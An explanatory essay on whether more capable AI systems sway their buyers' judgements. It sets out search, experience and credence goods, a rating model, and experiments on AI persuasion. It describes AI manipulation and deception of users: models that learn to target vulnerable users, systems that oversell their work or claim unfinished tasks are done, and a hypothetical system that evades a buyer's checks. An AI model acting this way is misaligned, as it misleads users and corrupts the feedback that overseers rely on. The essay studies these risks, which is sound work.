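# Do more capable AI systems make their buyers easier to sway?

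## How people who buy AI judge what they bought

In this debate, a buyer is a person or organisation that chooses, pays for or keeps using an artificial intelligence (AI) product, such as a chatbot, coding assistant or research tool. Vendors mostly charge by the month or by the amount of use, so buyers repeatedly decide whether to keep paying. Vendors treat buyers' ratings, renewals, cancellations and switches to a rival as market feedback on how good the product is.

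Some people expect this feedback to keep AI well behaved, because buyers drop AI that serves them badly and the systems that last are the ones that treat buyers well. *AI values will be shaped by a variety of forces*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the more general point that companies usually cater to what their customers want, and those that don't generally lose to companies that do. The post predicts that market forces and regulation will shape the values of future AI systems more than the developers' own values will, assuming that developers solve the technical problems of alignment (getting a system to pursue the aims people intend for it). A commenter on another post, *Want to win the AGI race?*, distinguishes consumer demand for safe systems from pressure by governments, the media and industry standards. Only that outside pressure could work if every customer judged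 badly.

Buyers drop an AI when they believe it serves them badly, whether or not it does. This is harmless when they are right. When they are wrong, the market rewards whatever makes them believe they are well served, so a poor product keeps its revenue if its customers are content, and a good one loses revenue if people find it curt. The claim that markets select for well-behaved AI therefore depends partly on how well buyers judge it.

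### What a judgement can rest on

Suppose the owner of a small firm that makes bakery ovens wants to know whether to start selling in Poland, so she asks an AI research tool for a market report. Ten minutes later she has thirty pages, with an estimate that the Polish market is 4,000 such ovens a year and growing by 8% annually, and a recommendation to go ahead. The tool then prompts her to rate the report out of five.

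A buyer who asks an AI tool for a market report may judge it by how the exchange felt. The tool was quick and polite, it called her question shrewd, and the report reads well. Only she can say whether she enjoyed the exchange. That enjoyment is most of what people pay for in some products, such as games and companion chatbots, but it is a by-product of a market report.

She may also judge the report by what she believes it achieved, such as telling her the size of the Polish market and saving her a consultant's fee. These beliefs can be false without making her less satisfied, for example if the figure of 4,000 wrongly includes ovens for home kitchens and she doesn't notice.

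Or she may check the AI's figure with a Polish trade association, whose own count is 1,500. The figure is a checkable outcome, meaning a result the buyer can compare with a standard the AI did not supply, at a cost low enough that she actually does so. Asking the same tool whether its figures are right doesn't count because the check isn't independent, and hiring a consultant to redo the work may well be too expensive.

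If a check always catches the error, a buyer gains by paying to check an AI system's report when *pL* is greater than *c*. Here *p* is her estimate of the chance that the report is badly wrong, *L* is the loss she would avoid by finding out in time, and *c* is the cost of checking. With €100,000 at stake and a consultant who charges €10,000, she should check only if she puts the chance of a bad error above 10%. But a fluent, confident report can lower her estimate without being any more accurate, so how the exchange felt can affect whether she checks at all.

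Waiting to see what happens is cheaper, but the results are harder to interpret. If she enters Poland and sells 90 ovens in the first year when the report forecast 200, the report may have been wrong, but her price may also have been too high or her salesman lazy. If the report had advised her to stay out and she had followed it, she would have no sales figures to check it against.

### Goods that buyers can and cannot judge

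Economists studied this problem long before anyone sold AI. In 1970, the American economist Phillip Nelson classified product qualities by when the customer learns about them, and Nelson (1974), *Advertising as Information*, restated the distinction with two examples. The style of a dress is a search quality, because the shopper can inspect it before paying. The taste of a brand of canned tuna is an experience quality, because she has to buy a can to find out. Economists call a product a search good or an experience good depending on which kind of quality matters most in it.

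Customers control sellers differently in the two cases. A customer can catch a false advertisement for a dress before she pays, so the seller loses credibility and wastes time on someone who doesn't buy. Nelson allowed that the seller can still exaggerate somewhat, up to the cost of her trip to the shop. With tuna, her main control is whether she buys the brand again. Nelson argued that this is enough to keep sellers honest about what a product is for, since a firm whose customers all want a stomach remedy does better to make one than to sell them a foot balm as one. But it doesn't keep sellers honest about how their product compares with others. The maker of the least soothing stomach remedy has as much reason to advertise it as the most soothing as the maker of the best one does, so the claim carries no information. In Nelson's account, a sensible customer tries several brands and then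 stays with the best.

AI products can be either search goods or experience goods. A logo from an image generator with a free preview is close to a search good, because the buyer can see whether she likes it before paying. A tool that transcribes meetings is an experience good. After a month of transcripts from meetings she attended, the buyer knows how often the tool garbles names and can decide whether to renew. The claim that markets select for good behaviour fits products like the transcriber best, because a renewal is a repeat purchase by a buyer who has learned something about the product.

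Three years after Nelson's original paper, Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence qualities, which are "expensive to judge even after purchase" (quoted in Lantzy, Stewart and Hamilton, 2014, *Credence Services*). Repairs are the standard example. If a mechanic replaces an engine that needed only a small adjustment, the car runs just as it would have after the adjustment, and the customer does not perceive the difference, as Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) point out in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*. He can tell whether the problem has gone away, but not whether he got the right treatment or too much of it, and sometimes not whether the mechanic did the work on the bill at all. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, similarly say that the customer can judge whether a service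 was sufficient but not whether it was necessary. They attribute the problem to the combination of the expert's superior knowledge and the saving from having one expert both diagnose and repair.

An AI tool that reviews contracts is a credence good for most of the firms that might buy it. Suppose it reads a supply agreement and recommends six extra clauses, and the firm adds them and signs. If five years pass without a dispute, the firm still can't tell whether it needed those clauses, or whether the tool missed a dangerous one that no one has yet invoked. In one respect this buyer is worse off than the car owner, who at least notices when the mechanic has done too little, because the car won't start.

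The economists' mechanic knows which repair the car needs and may lie about it, but the vendor of the contract tool may not know whether the six clauses were necessary. The buyer may therefore get unnecessary clauses by mistake, without anyone cheating. In both cases, the buyer cannot tell whether the work was needed.

Nor does a credence good always mean a failed market. In the model that Dulleck and Kerschbamer built, sellers have reason to be honest under three conditions. Customers must be alike, it must be much cheaper to have one expert do both diagnosis and repair, and customers must either be able to verify which treatment they got or have legal protection against getting too little. Chiu and Karni, who let customers differ in their patience and in what a second opinion costs them, find no equilibrium free of fraud. These are results about models, and they depend heavily on the assumptions.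 (Economists have also run experiments on credence goods, which bear on whether reputation can repair such markets.)

Few products are purely one kind. Lantzy and colleagues observe that a restaurant diner can read the price before ordering and learn the taste by eating, but cannot confirm that the ingredients were organic. Similarly, the oven maker sees the length and layout of her report at once, finds out in a meeting with her bank whether it is convenient to use, and may never learn whether 8% was a sound estimate of growth.

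### The same product, different buyers

Which of the three kinds an AI product belongs to depends on the buyer as well as the product. Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that a customer who can do the diagnosis himself, such as a patient with medical training, may face no credence problem at all. They cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Doctors' families may differ from other people in health and habits, so expertise need not explain the whole gap, but the gap is in the direction the theory predicts.

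For example, three people might ask an AI system for the same short script to merge two customer lists and remove the duplicates.

- An experienced programmer reads the forty lines before running them. She notices that the script treats any two customers with the same name as one person, and asks for a correction. For her it is a search good.
- An office manager cannot read code, but he has last month's lists, which he merged by hand. He runs the script on them, gets a shorter list than he should, and has learned something about the tool. For him it is an experience good.
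- A novice who has just started a business runs the script, gets a tidy file and is pleased. Some of her customers have vanished from it. She has no earlier list to compare, and a customer who hears nothing from her is unlikely to write in and explain why. For her it is a credence good.

If the system prompts users for a rating, the novice may well give the highest of the three. The programmer can also lose her advantage. She can read forty lines of code, but if the system produces twenty thousand overnight, she will run some tests and skim the rest, which puts her closer to the office manager's position, or on some points the novice's.

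Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) note in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* that users often cannot verify an AI system's quality before or after use, and they built a small simulated market to study how people respond. Participants worked on three tasks, including spotting deceptive hotel reviews, over ten rounds. In each round they could delegate the decision to a system they chose from a pool that included poor ones. With no information about quality, participants used AI too little when poor systems were rare and too much when they were common, and they learned only a little across the rounds. The slow learning may not carry over to a real product, because ten rounds is short next to a year's subscription and the experiment reduced quality to two scores. Some errors also worked against the seller. Even participants who saw full information delegated only about 58%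 of predictions to systems that were right 90% of the time.

### Capability gap and sway

The programmer, the manager and the novice differ in what economists would call expertise. For AI the useful measure is relative, because the system changes as well as the buyer. The capability gap is the difference between what an AI system can do and what its buyer can do or evaluate unaided. A buyer may be able to evaluate work she could not do, just as someone who could never solve a hard sudoku can check a finished one in a minute. The oven maker has a gap in both, since she could not have written the report and cannot tell by reading it whether the market figure is right. Market feedback is weakened by the gap in evaluating.

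Sway is a change in a buyer's judgement of a product that isn't explained by a change in the product's real worth to her, meaning how much better off it leaves her by her own aims. It can happen without the vendor or the system intending it. It can also lower her judgement, as when a user gives a tool a lower rating because its answer was correct but unwelcome. If a user wants a chatbot for company, pleasantness is part of its worth, so a higher rating for a more pleasant chatbot is not a sign of sway.

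Honest persuasion changes judgements too. Suppose the research tool adds a page that explains how it arrived at 4,000 ovens, with sources the owner can open. If the page helps her plan her production better, the report is worth more to her, and her rating should go up. The case is harder if she had underrated a sound report and the page shows her its worth. The report's worth has not changed, so the definition, read literally, seems to cover this case as well. But this is a correction, because the worth the report already had explains her new judgement.

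One way to tell whether an addition to a report informs the buyer or sways her is to consider what it would do for a bad report. Say a business owner would give four stars out of five to a sound report and also to one with a wrong market figure. Adding a page of sources raises the sound report to five and, once she has followed the links, lowers the faulty one to two. Adding a cover note that praises her business instinct raises both to five. The note sways her even when the report is sound and five stars is a fair rating, because it would have worked as well on the faulty one. Roughly, the argument that more capable AI sways its buyers more is that a widening capability gap makes effects like the note's stronger and harder for buyers to notice.

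Ratings also shape the product itself. Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the usual procedure, people compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score well with the reward model. The people who compare answers are often contractors, though a developer can also use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks of its own users. The procedure optimises for what raters prefer, and a rater may know as little about Polish bakeries as the oven maker does. If raters tend to prefer the report with the flattering note, training pushes the next version of the tool towards flattering notes, and every buyer gets that version, including those who would have checked.

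## The argument that more capable AI sways its buyers more

A flattering cover note that pleases raters can spread to every buyer of one product. The wider argument is that this kind of problem grows as AI systems improve. Its parts come from writing about AI risk, most of it concerned with voters and governments. Applied to buyers, it has four premises:

1. An AI system's skill at shaping people's judgements grows with its general capability.
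2. Buyers' resistance to that skill grows more slowly.
3. Training, the vendor's choices or the system's own aims turn the skill on the buyer's evaluation of the product.
4. Buyers leave enough of what they pay for unchecked that the skill has something to work on.

The conclusion is that market feedback tracks the real worth of AI products less and less.

Premises 1 and 2 compare two rates of change, so evidence that AI has become more persuasive is only half the evidence the argument requires. Premise 3 is needed because a system could be good at flattery and never use it on the people who rate it. Premise 4 is needed because persuasive skill wouldn't matter if buyers could easily see mistakes, as they can in a sudoku with two sevens in a row.

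The conclusion doesn't imply that buyers end up worse off than before. The oven maker could get a better report in 2028 than in 2026 and still be less able to tell which of two vendors sells the better report. So evidence that AI products keep improving doesn't refute the argument.

### Where the premises come from

The clearest source for premise 3 is *What failure looks like*, by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019). Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, but there is no such test for messages meant to help Bob work out whether he should vote for her. Machine learning is trial and error on a huge scale, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between how well people can pursue goals they can measure quickly and goals they can't. Profit is easy to measure, and he predicts that firms will eventually pursue it mostly by manipulating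 consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. His example closest to a buyer of AI advice is an investor who wants to do some good in the world and whose advisers manipulate him into thinking he has.

Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, applies the same idea to chatbots and explains why training them to persuade is cheaper than training them to explain things correctly. Raters can report whether a system persuaded them, but checking an explanation takes experts. Barnes calculates that $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute conversations with raters paid $20 an hour. She adds that developers can produce a persuasive system without intending to, because training on customers' raw feedback will tend to produce one that tells people what they want to hear.

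In *Persuasion Tools* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo discusses the race in premises 1 and 2. He expects both persuasion and the defences against it to improve, with the balance shifting gradually towards persuasion by an amount that "isn't huge". His main reason is that persuasion tools benefit directly from progress in AI and data. A propagandist used to wait a long time for a noisy signal of what had worked, whereas a chatbot can learn from millions of conversations with similar people. He labels the essay speculation, and it is about ideologies rather than products.

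Barnes is more doubtful about premise 1 in its simplest form. Human ancestors who were easy to manipulate would have lost out to those who weren't, so she doesn't expect a stranger or an unfamiliar machine to easily change people's important decisions in a short conversation. She also notes that most attempts at political persuasion have small effects. But she thinks a lack of personal contact is what limits persuasion. Friends and partners probably influence people far more than advertisements do, and an AI assistant could spend as much time with a user as a friend or partner does.

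Barnes also describes a route that depends on trust. An assistant answers well on everyday matters where the user knows the truth, so she comes to rely on it where she doesn't. For example, the oven maker might believe her tool's figure for the Polish market because it got her delivery schedules right for a year. Barnes gave a 30% chance that such an assistant would be technically possible at least a year before AI could plan over long horizons, though she called her numbers "very made-up". She judged the whole threat to be perhaps a tenth the size of standard alignment failures.

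*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (Rushing, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, is the most pessimistic of the four texts. Cody Rushing thinks a persuasive AI is better pictured as a trusted adviser than as a salesman. In the post's main example, a politician ignores an AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, and his state then spends $40 million on emergency repairs. He learns to listen, and later he believes the AI when it falsely tells him that a longtime human adviser is undermining him. Rushing expects AI to convince people of slightly crazy things, but not that 1 + 1 = 3.

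Rushing also gives a reason for premise 2 that applies well to buyers. If an AI is very competent, people who resist it by distrusting it and checking its work will move more slowly than people who don't, and will lose out to them. A firm that hires a consultant to redo every AI report could go bankrupt even if it is right to do so.

A commenter on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* objects that people would be deferring to the AI because it is competent, not because it persuaded them. The commenter adds that biased human advisers already have a good deal of influence and have not been deadly to democracies. Rushing replies that the AI's persuasive skill may not need to be "that good", because trust comes from visible success and from control over what people read. If that is right, premise 1 could be true even if AI never gets much better at rhetoric. The objection is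 still partly right, since deferring to a competent adviser is usually sensible. Deference counts as sway only when the buyer trusts the adviser more than its work on that kind of question justifies.

In a segment of the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *AGI disagreements and misconceptions*, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that even superhuman AI won't be that persuasive, which contradicts premise 1. A commenter on *What failure looks like* disputes premise 2, expecting people to use AI to improve their own reasoning as the systems improve. If so, more capable AI could also make buyers harder to sway.

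### A model of the rating

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that a buyer rates a product out of ten as

Rating = *Q* + (1 − *c*)*s*

where *Q* is the product's real quality, *c* is the share of that quality the buyer checks, and *s* is the sway on the rest. (In the previous section *c* stood for the cost of a check; here it is a share between 0 and 1.) A buyer who checks everything gives the product its real quality as a rating, and a buyer who checks nothing adds the whole of *s*.

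An honest product has *Q* = 7 and *s* = 0, so it gets 7 from everyone. A worse product has *Q* = 6, but it sways its buyers. Its ratings depend on how much they check:

| Share checked (*c*) | Honest product | Swaying product, *s* = 2 | Swaying product, *s* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 7 | 7.5 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| 0.75 | 7 | 6.5 | 7 |
| 1 | 7 | 6 | 6 |

With *s* = 2, the worse product wins whenever the buyer checks less than half, and with *s* = 4, whenever she checks less than three quarters.

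In general, let *d* be the difference in real quality. The worse product wins when (1 − *c*)*s* is greater than *d*, which is the same as

*c* < 1 − *d*/*s*

If *s* is no larger than *d*, the worse product never wins, however little the buyer checks. As *s* grows, the threshold rises towards 1 but never reaches it, and each doubling of *s* adds less than the last. Raising *s* from 2*d* to 4*d* lifts the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75, but doubling it again lifts the threshold only to 0.875. A buyer who checks 90% of a product's quality would choose correctly until *s* was ten times *d*.

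The threshold depends on the difference in quality between the two products, not on how good each one is. If both improve by two points, to 9 and 8, the buyer is just as likely to pick the wrong one as before. The argument can therefore be true even in a market where every product is getting better.

The model leaves out some effects that help the honest product. It assumes that a check only removes the sway on the part the buyer checked, but a real buyer who catches an invented figure may well cancel her subscription. The model also leaves out some effects that help the worse, swaying product. It treats *c* as fixed, although a reassuring product can make its buyer check less. For example, when *s* = 2, a buyer who checks 0.6 gives the swaying product 6.8 and prefers the honest one. If the swaying product's confident manner leads her to check only 0.4, she gives it 7.2, with *s* unchanged.

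### What each reply changes in the model

There are three main replies to the argument, and they act on different quantities.

The reply that progress comes mostly in checkable results is a claim about *c* or *d*. A buyer who checks 0.6 when *s* = 4 rates the swaying product 7.6, higher than the honest one. If the honest vendor improves its product to 8 and the other doesn't improve, *d* rises to 2, the threshold falls to 0.5 and she chooses the honest product. If both vendors make the same progress, *d* doesn't change, and the reply depends on *c* rising.

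Barnes's point about trust is a difficulty for the version that relies on *c*. Suppose that progress raises the share a buyer checks from 0.5 to 0.6, and that a year of correct answers on the checked part makes her trust the rest more, so that *s* goes from 2 to 4. The swaying product's rating rises from 7 to 7.6. She is checking more and judging worse. (Her extra trust would be justified if the unchecked work were as good as the checked work, so the question is how closely the two go together.)

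Reputation and reviews add other people's checks to the buyer's own. If she checks 0.3 and reviewers check a different 0.3, *c* is effectively 0.6, which is enough when *s* = 2 but not when *s* = 4. If reviewers check the same easy things she does, *c* stays at 0.3. A review by someone who checked nothing doesn't raise *c*, and it may raise *s* if it repeats the product's flattering account of itself.

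Rival products limit *s*. A rival might show the buyer what the swaying product left out of its report, reducing *s* from 4 to 2. A rival can also keep up by swaying the buyer itself, in which case *s* in the threshold becomes the difference between the two products' amounts. If the better product sways by 2 and the worse one by 4, the threshold is 0.5, the same as if the better product had stayed honest and exposed its competitor. The buyer chooses correctly equally often in both cases, but when both products sway, both ratings are inflated and the better vendor has learned that swaying customers is profitable.

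### Stronger sway and more people swayed

"More capable AI sways its buyers more" could mean that each buyer becomes easier to sway, or that AI sways more buyers. Suppose there are 100 buyers, spread evenly from those who check nothing to those who check everything. Raising *s* from 2 to 4 strengthens the sway on each buyer, which increases the number who prefer the worse product from about 50 to about 75.

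The share of buyers who prefer the worse product can also rise while *s* stays at 2. Suppose instead that 30 of the 100 buyers check less than half of what they get. The product then becomes so easy to use that 100 novices start paying for it, and 80 of them check less than half. The share who prefer the worse product rises from 30% to 55% (110 of 200), though nobody has become easier to sway. An experiment that measures how far AI moves a fixed group of participants would miss this increase. The same thing happens when an existing buyer starts using AI for work she can't evaluate, like the programmer who moves from forty lines of code to twenty thousand.

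AI can also sway a few people a lot. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to get good feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

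In the rating model, a sway of 4 on the 2% of buyers who check nothing adds only 0.08 to the average rating, far too little to outweigh a full point of quality in the market. But training often compares nearly identical versions of a system. If the manipulative version were worse by only 0.05 on average, the extra 0.08 would let it win. So sway too small to determine which product people buy may still determine how the next version behaves. The users in the experiment were simulated, and real people might complain more or be harder to identify.

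### Accidental and intended sway

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) explains that some researchers leave intent out of their definition of deception by AI, as the definition of sway also does. On that broad definition, a system deceives whenever its outputs are false or lead to false beliefs, so there is no need to decide whether a language model has intentions. But intent still matters for working out what would reduce the sway.

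Accidental sway comes from a training signal that rewards the wrong thing. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports, from its author's experience, that current systems oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on larger and harder tasks. This could happen because raters approved of work that looked finished. In that case, a developer can reduce this behavior by improving the signal, for example by paying experts to check more of the work.

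Vendors can also sway buyers on purpose. Barnes reports that Replika, a company that sells companion chatbots, made users feel guilty and misled them about the chatbot's ability to grow and learn, to keep them talking. A better training signal wouldn't solve this, because the vendor is getting what it wants. Regulators and angry customers can at least find the vendor and put pressure on it.

Third, the system itself may have aims that the buyer's approval would serve. In the second half of *What failure looks like*, Christiano worries that training may produce systems that seek influence, and that these would score well because good scores are a way to get it. Favouring systems that seem nice would then make seeming nice the best strategy for all of them. Rushing goes further and assumes that the AI is trying hard to convince people of particular falsehoods, either because someone tampered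 with its training or because it seeks power.

A more capable system could get past the buyer's checks without flattery. Suppose she always checks the same half of a report, and the system has learned which half. It does work of quality 7 on that half and quality 5 on the other, so the report's real quality is 6. She finds nothing wrong, assumes the rest is just as good and rates the report 7, the same as an honest product whose work is 7 throughout. Checking parts that the system couldn't predict would help her more than checking more of the report.

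Christiano thinks there is no sharp distinction between a system that pursues a bad measure of success and one that has stopped pursuing the measure at all. He also wrote in the comments that his median expectation is that people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. The argument about buyers doesn't depend on whether he is right. Any one of the three causes in premise 3 is enough to make it true, so someone who thinks AI systems have no aims of their own can still accept it if they think training is careless.

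## Whether persuasive skill grows with capability

How much harm careless training can do depends on whether AI's persuasive skill grows with its general capability (premise 1) and outpaces buyers' resistance (premise 2). Most of the evidence comes from experiments on politics. Participants typically rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, talk to a chatbot that argues for it, and then rate their agreement again. Researchers report the effect as how many percentage points (pp) higher the average agreement ends up than in a control group that had no such conversation.

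### Bigger models and better-trained ones

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), also published in *Science*, is the most direct test of premise 1. It covered 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The researchers instructed each model to change participants' minds in conversations averaging nine minutes. The largest models took more than 10,000 times as much computation to train as the smallest. Across all the models, a tenfold increase in training computation was associated with an increase of 1.59 percentage points in the persuasive effect.

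That average mixes the influence of a model's size with that of its post-training. Post-training, which includes RLHF, is the stage in which a developer adjusts a model that has learned from a huge body of text to behave as an assistant. Companies do it differently and mostly in secret, so a big model may be persuasive because of its size or because of its post-training. The researchers therefore gave open models of many sizes the same post-training. Among these models, the persuasive effect rose by 1.83 pp for each tenfold increase. Among models that companies had post-trained themselves, it rose by only 0.32 pp, and the plausible range, from −1.18 to 1.85, includes no rise.

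Four of the companies' models show why the trend is so weak. The computation figures are outside estimates because OpenAI and xAI don't publish theirs.

| Model | Training computation (GPT-4o = 1) | Persuasive effect (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 1 | 8.62 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 1 | 11.76 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 5.5 | 10.51 |
| Grok-3 | about 12 | 9.05 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are the same size and differ only in their post-training, but the newer one was 3.50 pp more persuasive in a head-to-head comparison. That is more than the 3.19 pp gain the fitted trend predicts from a hundredfold increase in computation. The newer version may also have been better at other things, so its lead doesn't prove that persuasion is separate from general capability. But it does mean a buyer can't tell which of two products will be more persuasive from model size alone.

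Training a model specifically to persuade also makes it more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a reward model that predicted how much a reply would change the other person's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 pp to about 9 pp, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Companies' own models gained much less, about 0.6 pp on average. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) likewise reports that reinforcement learning made even small models significantly more persuasive. Premise 1 is therefore true in a weak form. Larger models are more persuasive if everything else is equal, but a developer who selects for persuasion can make a small model as persuasive as a far larger one that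 wasn't optimized this way.

### More claims and more mistakes

The more persuasive models were mainly the ones that packed the most information into a conversation. The researchers tried eight sets of instructions, including one to tell stories and one to appeal to the participant's moral values. The most effective set told the model to give facts and evidence, and had an effect of 10.60 percentage points, against 8.34 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring arguments to what the model knew about the participant added less than half a percentage point on average, while each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.30 percentage points more persuasion.

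When instructed to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate. A participant who got the facts version therefore received nine or ten inaccurate claims instead of about two.

Among the open models with identical post-training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Accuracy fell instead when the researchers or the companies changed the instructions or the post-training in ways that raised persuasion. The errors seem to be a by-product of producing so many claims, rather than what persuaded people. When the researchers told one large model to make information up, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive.

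Persuasive skill can harm a buyer even when it is a by-product of training. Suppose the oven maker's research tool learns that reports with more figures get better ratings. Its next report could contain more wrong figures and convince her more, even if the tool hasn't learned to lie.

### AI against human persuaders

Comparing AI with people shows how persuasive AI has become, which matters because buyers have a lot of practice at resisting human sellers. It doesn't test premise 1 directly, because an AI system could become steadily more persuasive and still do worse than a good salesman.

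The best summary of the older comparisons, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), pooled seven experiments with 17,422 participants. On average, AI was 0.02 standard deviations more persuasive than humans, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Results varied across experiments far more than chance would explain, and no family of models was reliably better than the others. In one analysis that adjusted for topic and format, models of the GPT-3 generation were more persuasive than those of the GPT-4 generation. That would count against premise 1, but the analysis estimated five effects from twelve results, and the researchers warn that it may fit noise.

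Their search ended in May 2025, and the newest model in it was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In seven of the twelve comparisons, participants read a single message and couldn't reply. In the 2025 experiments on political issues, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%.

Newer models did beat people at persuasion in live conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, that compared how well models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 and several groups of human persuaders could sway 6,923 people. Most of the human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters among them, who included four world champions, chose the issues and had eight hours of paid time to research them.

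| Human persuaders | AI's lead on political attitudes (pp) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This narrowed the AI's lead from 6.0 to 4.1 percentage points, measured against its results in the same round of the experiment. No human persuader in either round did reliably better than the AI.

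The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write at roughly the debaters' length and speed. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. With these limits, its lead was 0.0 percentage points, with a plausible range from −1.7 to 1.6. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. Participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points out of 100, and their enjoyment ratings fell about half as much.

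So the AI's advantage came mostly from how much it wrote. There was little sign that it understood people's weaknesses better than a champion debater does, a skill one might expect to keep growing with intelligence. Reading time also limits how much an AI can usefully write in a conversation. Six replies of 294 words take a little over seven minutes to read at an ordinary speed, and the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, so the AI could at most double its output before participants had time only to read. To become much more persuasive than that, a model would have to choose better claims, and these experiments don't show how much that could help.

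A written report has room for more arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people may take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, and if so, a thirty-page report could impress the oven maker before she reads it. More claims also make a report harder to check thoroughly. If she has time to check three claims, she covers a quarter of a report that makes 12 but only 8% of one that makes 37, so *c* in the rating model falls from 0.25 to 0.08 with the same effort.

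These results don't establish that AI became more persuasive between 2025 and 2026. The AI's average effect was 13.9 percentage points in the first two of the newer experiments, compared with 11.8 for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o in the older ones. But the AI argued the same issues as the debaters, who had picked the ones they expected to argue most persuasively.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants donate any part of a £1 bonus after a conversation about the charity Save the Children. Those who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than a control group, and those who talked to professional canvassers gave 7 pence more. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the same charity.

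### Whether people resist

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), Hugo Mercier gives the general argument behind his doubts about AI persuasion, which is that people aren't gullible. He argues that they compare what they hear with what they already believe, want reasons, and keep track of who has been right before and who has something to gain. On his account, they reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice, and most propaganda and advertising changes few minds. Many of the false beliefs that do spread do very little harm to the people who hold them.

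In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They object that participants in persuasion tests often lose nothing by being persuaded, or at most a small bonus that goes to charity. This criticism applies to the experiments on political issues, because someone who is talked into a new view on housing policy loses nothing by it, and nearly as well to the donation experiment, where the most anyone could lose was £1.

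*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which mistakes did reduce participants' earnings. Participants were paid for correct answers in a ten-question quiz while a persuader in a chat window argued for one of the two possible answers. The persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for succeeding, was told to argue for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. An earlier version of this experiment is one of the seven in the meta-analysis.

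People who took the quiz alone got 70% right. The score was 82% when Claude argued for the right answer and 55% when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders arguing for the wrong answer lowered the score from 70% only to 62%. Participants followed Claude 89% of the time when it was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong, so they could partly tell the difference, which gives Mercier's view some support. But a 15-point drop when participants were paid for correct answers is hard to reconcile with a strong version of his view.

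In a follow-up, the researchers tested DeepSeek v3. It was not significantly more persuasive than people overall, but it was better than them at arguing for wrong answers.

#### Repeated exposure

Claude's lead over the human persuaders in the quiz also shrank, starting at about 13 points and falling by about one point with each question, which would leave about four points by the tenth. Most of the decline came on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues found that after participants had stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued against it, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. After the same experience with a human persuader, they followed the human almost as often as before.

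This is the best evidence against premise 2, because people quickly learned to discount an AI they had caught giving wrong answers. But Claude argued for the wrong answer about half the time. Someone who asks such an assistant ten questions has roughly a one in a thousand chance of getting no wrong answers. If a commercial product is wrong 5% of the time, that chance is about 60%. Users also have to recognize a wrong answer to learn from it. Buyers of a fairly reliable product will therefore learn much more slowly than the quiz takers did, and may not learn at all on questions they can't answer themselves.

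Repetition could also have the opposite result, by renewing an effect that would otherwise fade. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect from one conversation remained after a month. In the newer experiments, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp over five to ten months, while that of human persuaders fell from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, too little to detect. The effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months. But a subscriber may talk to the product every day and decide every month whether to keep it. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it.

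#### Knowledge and labels

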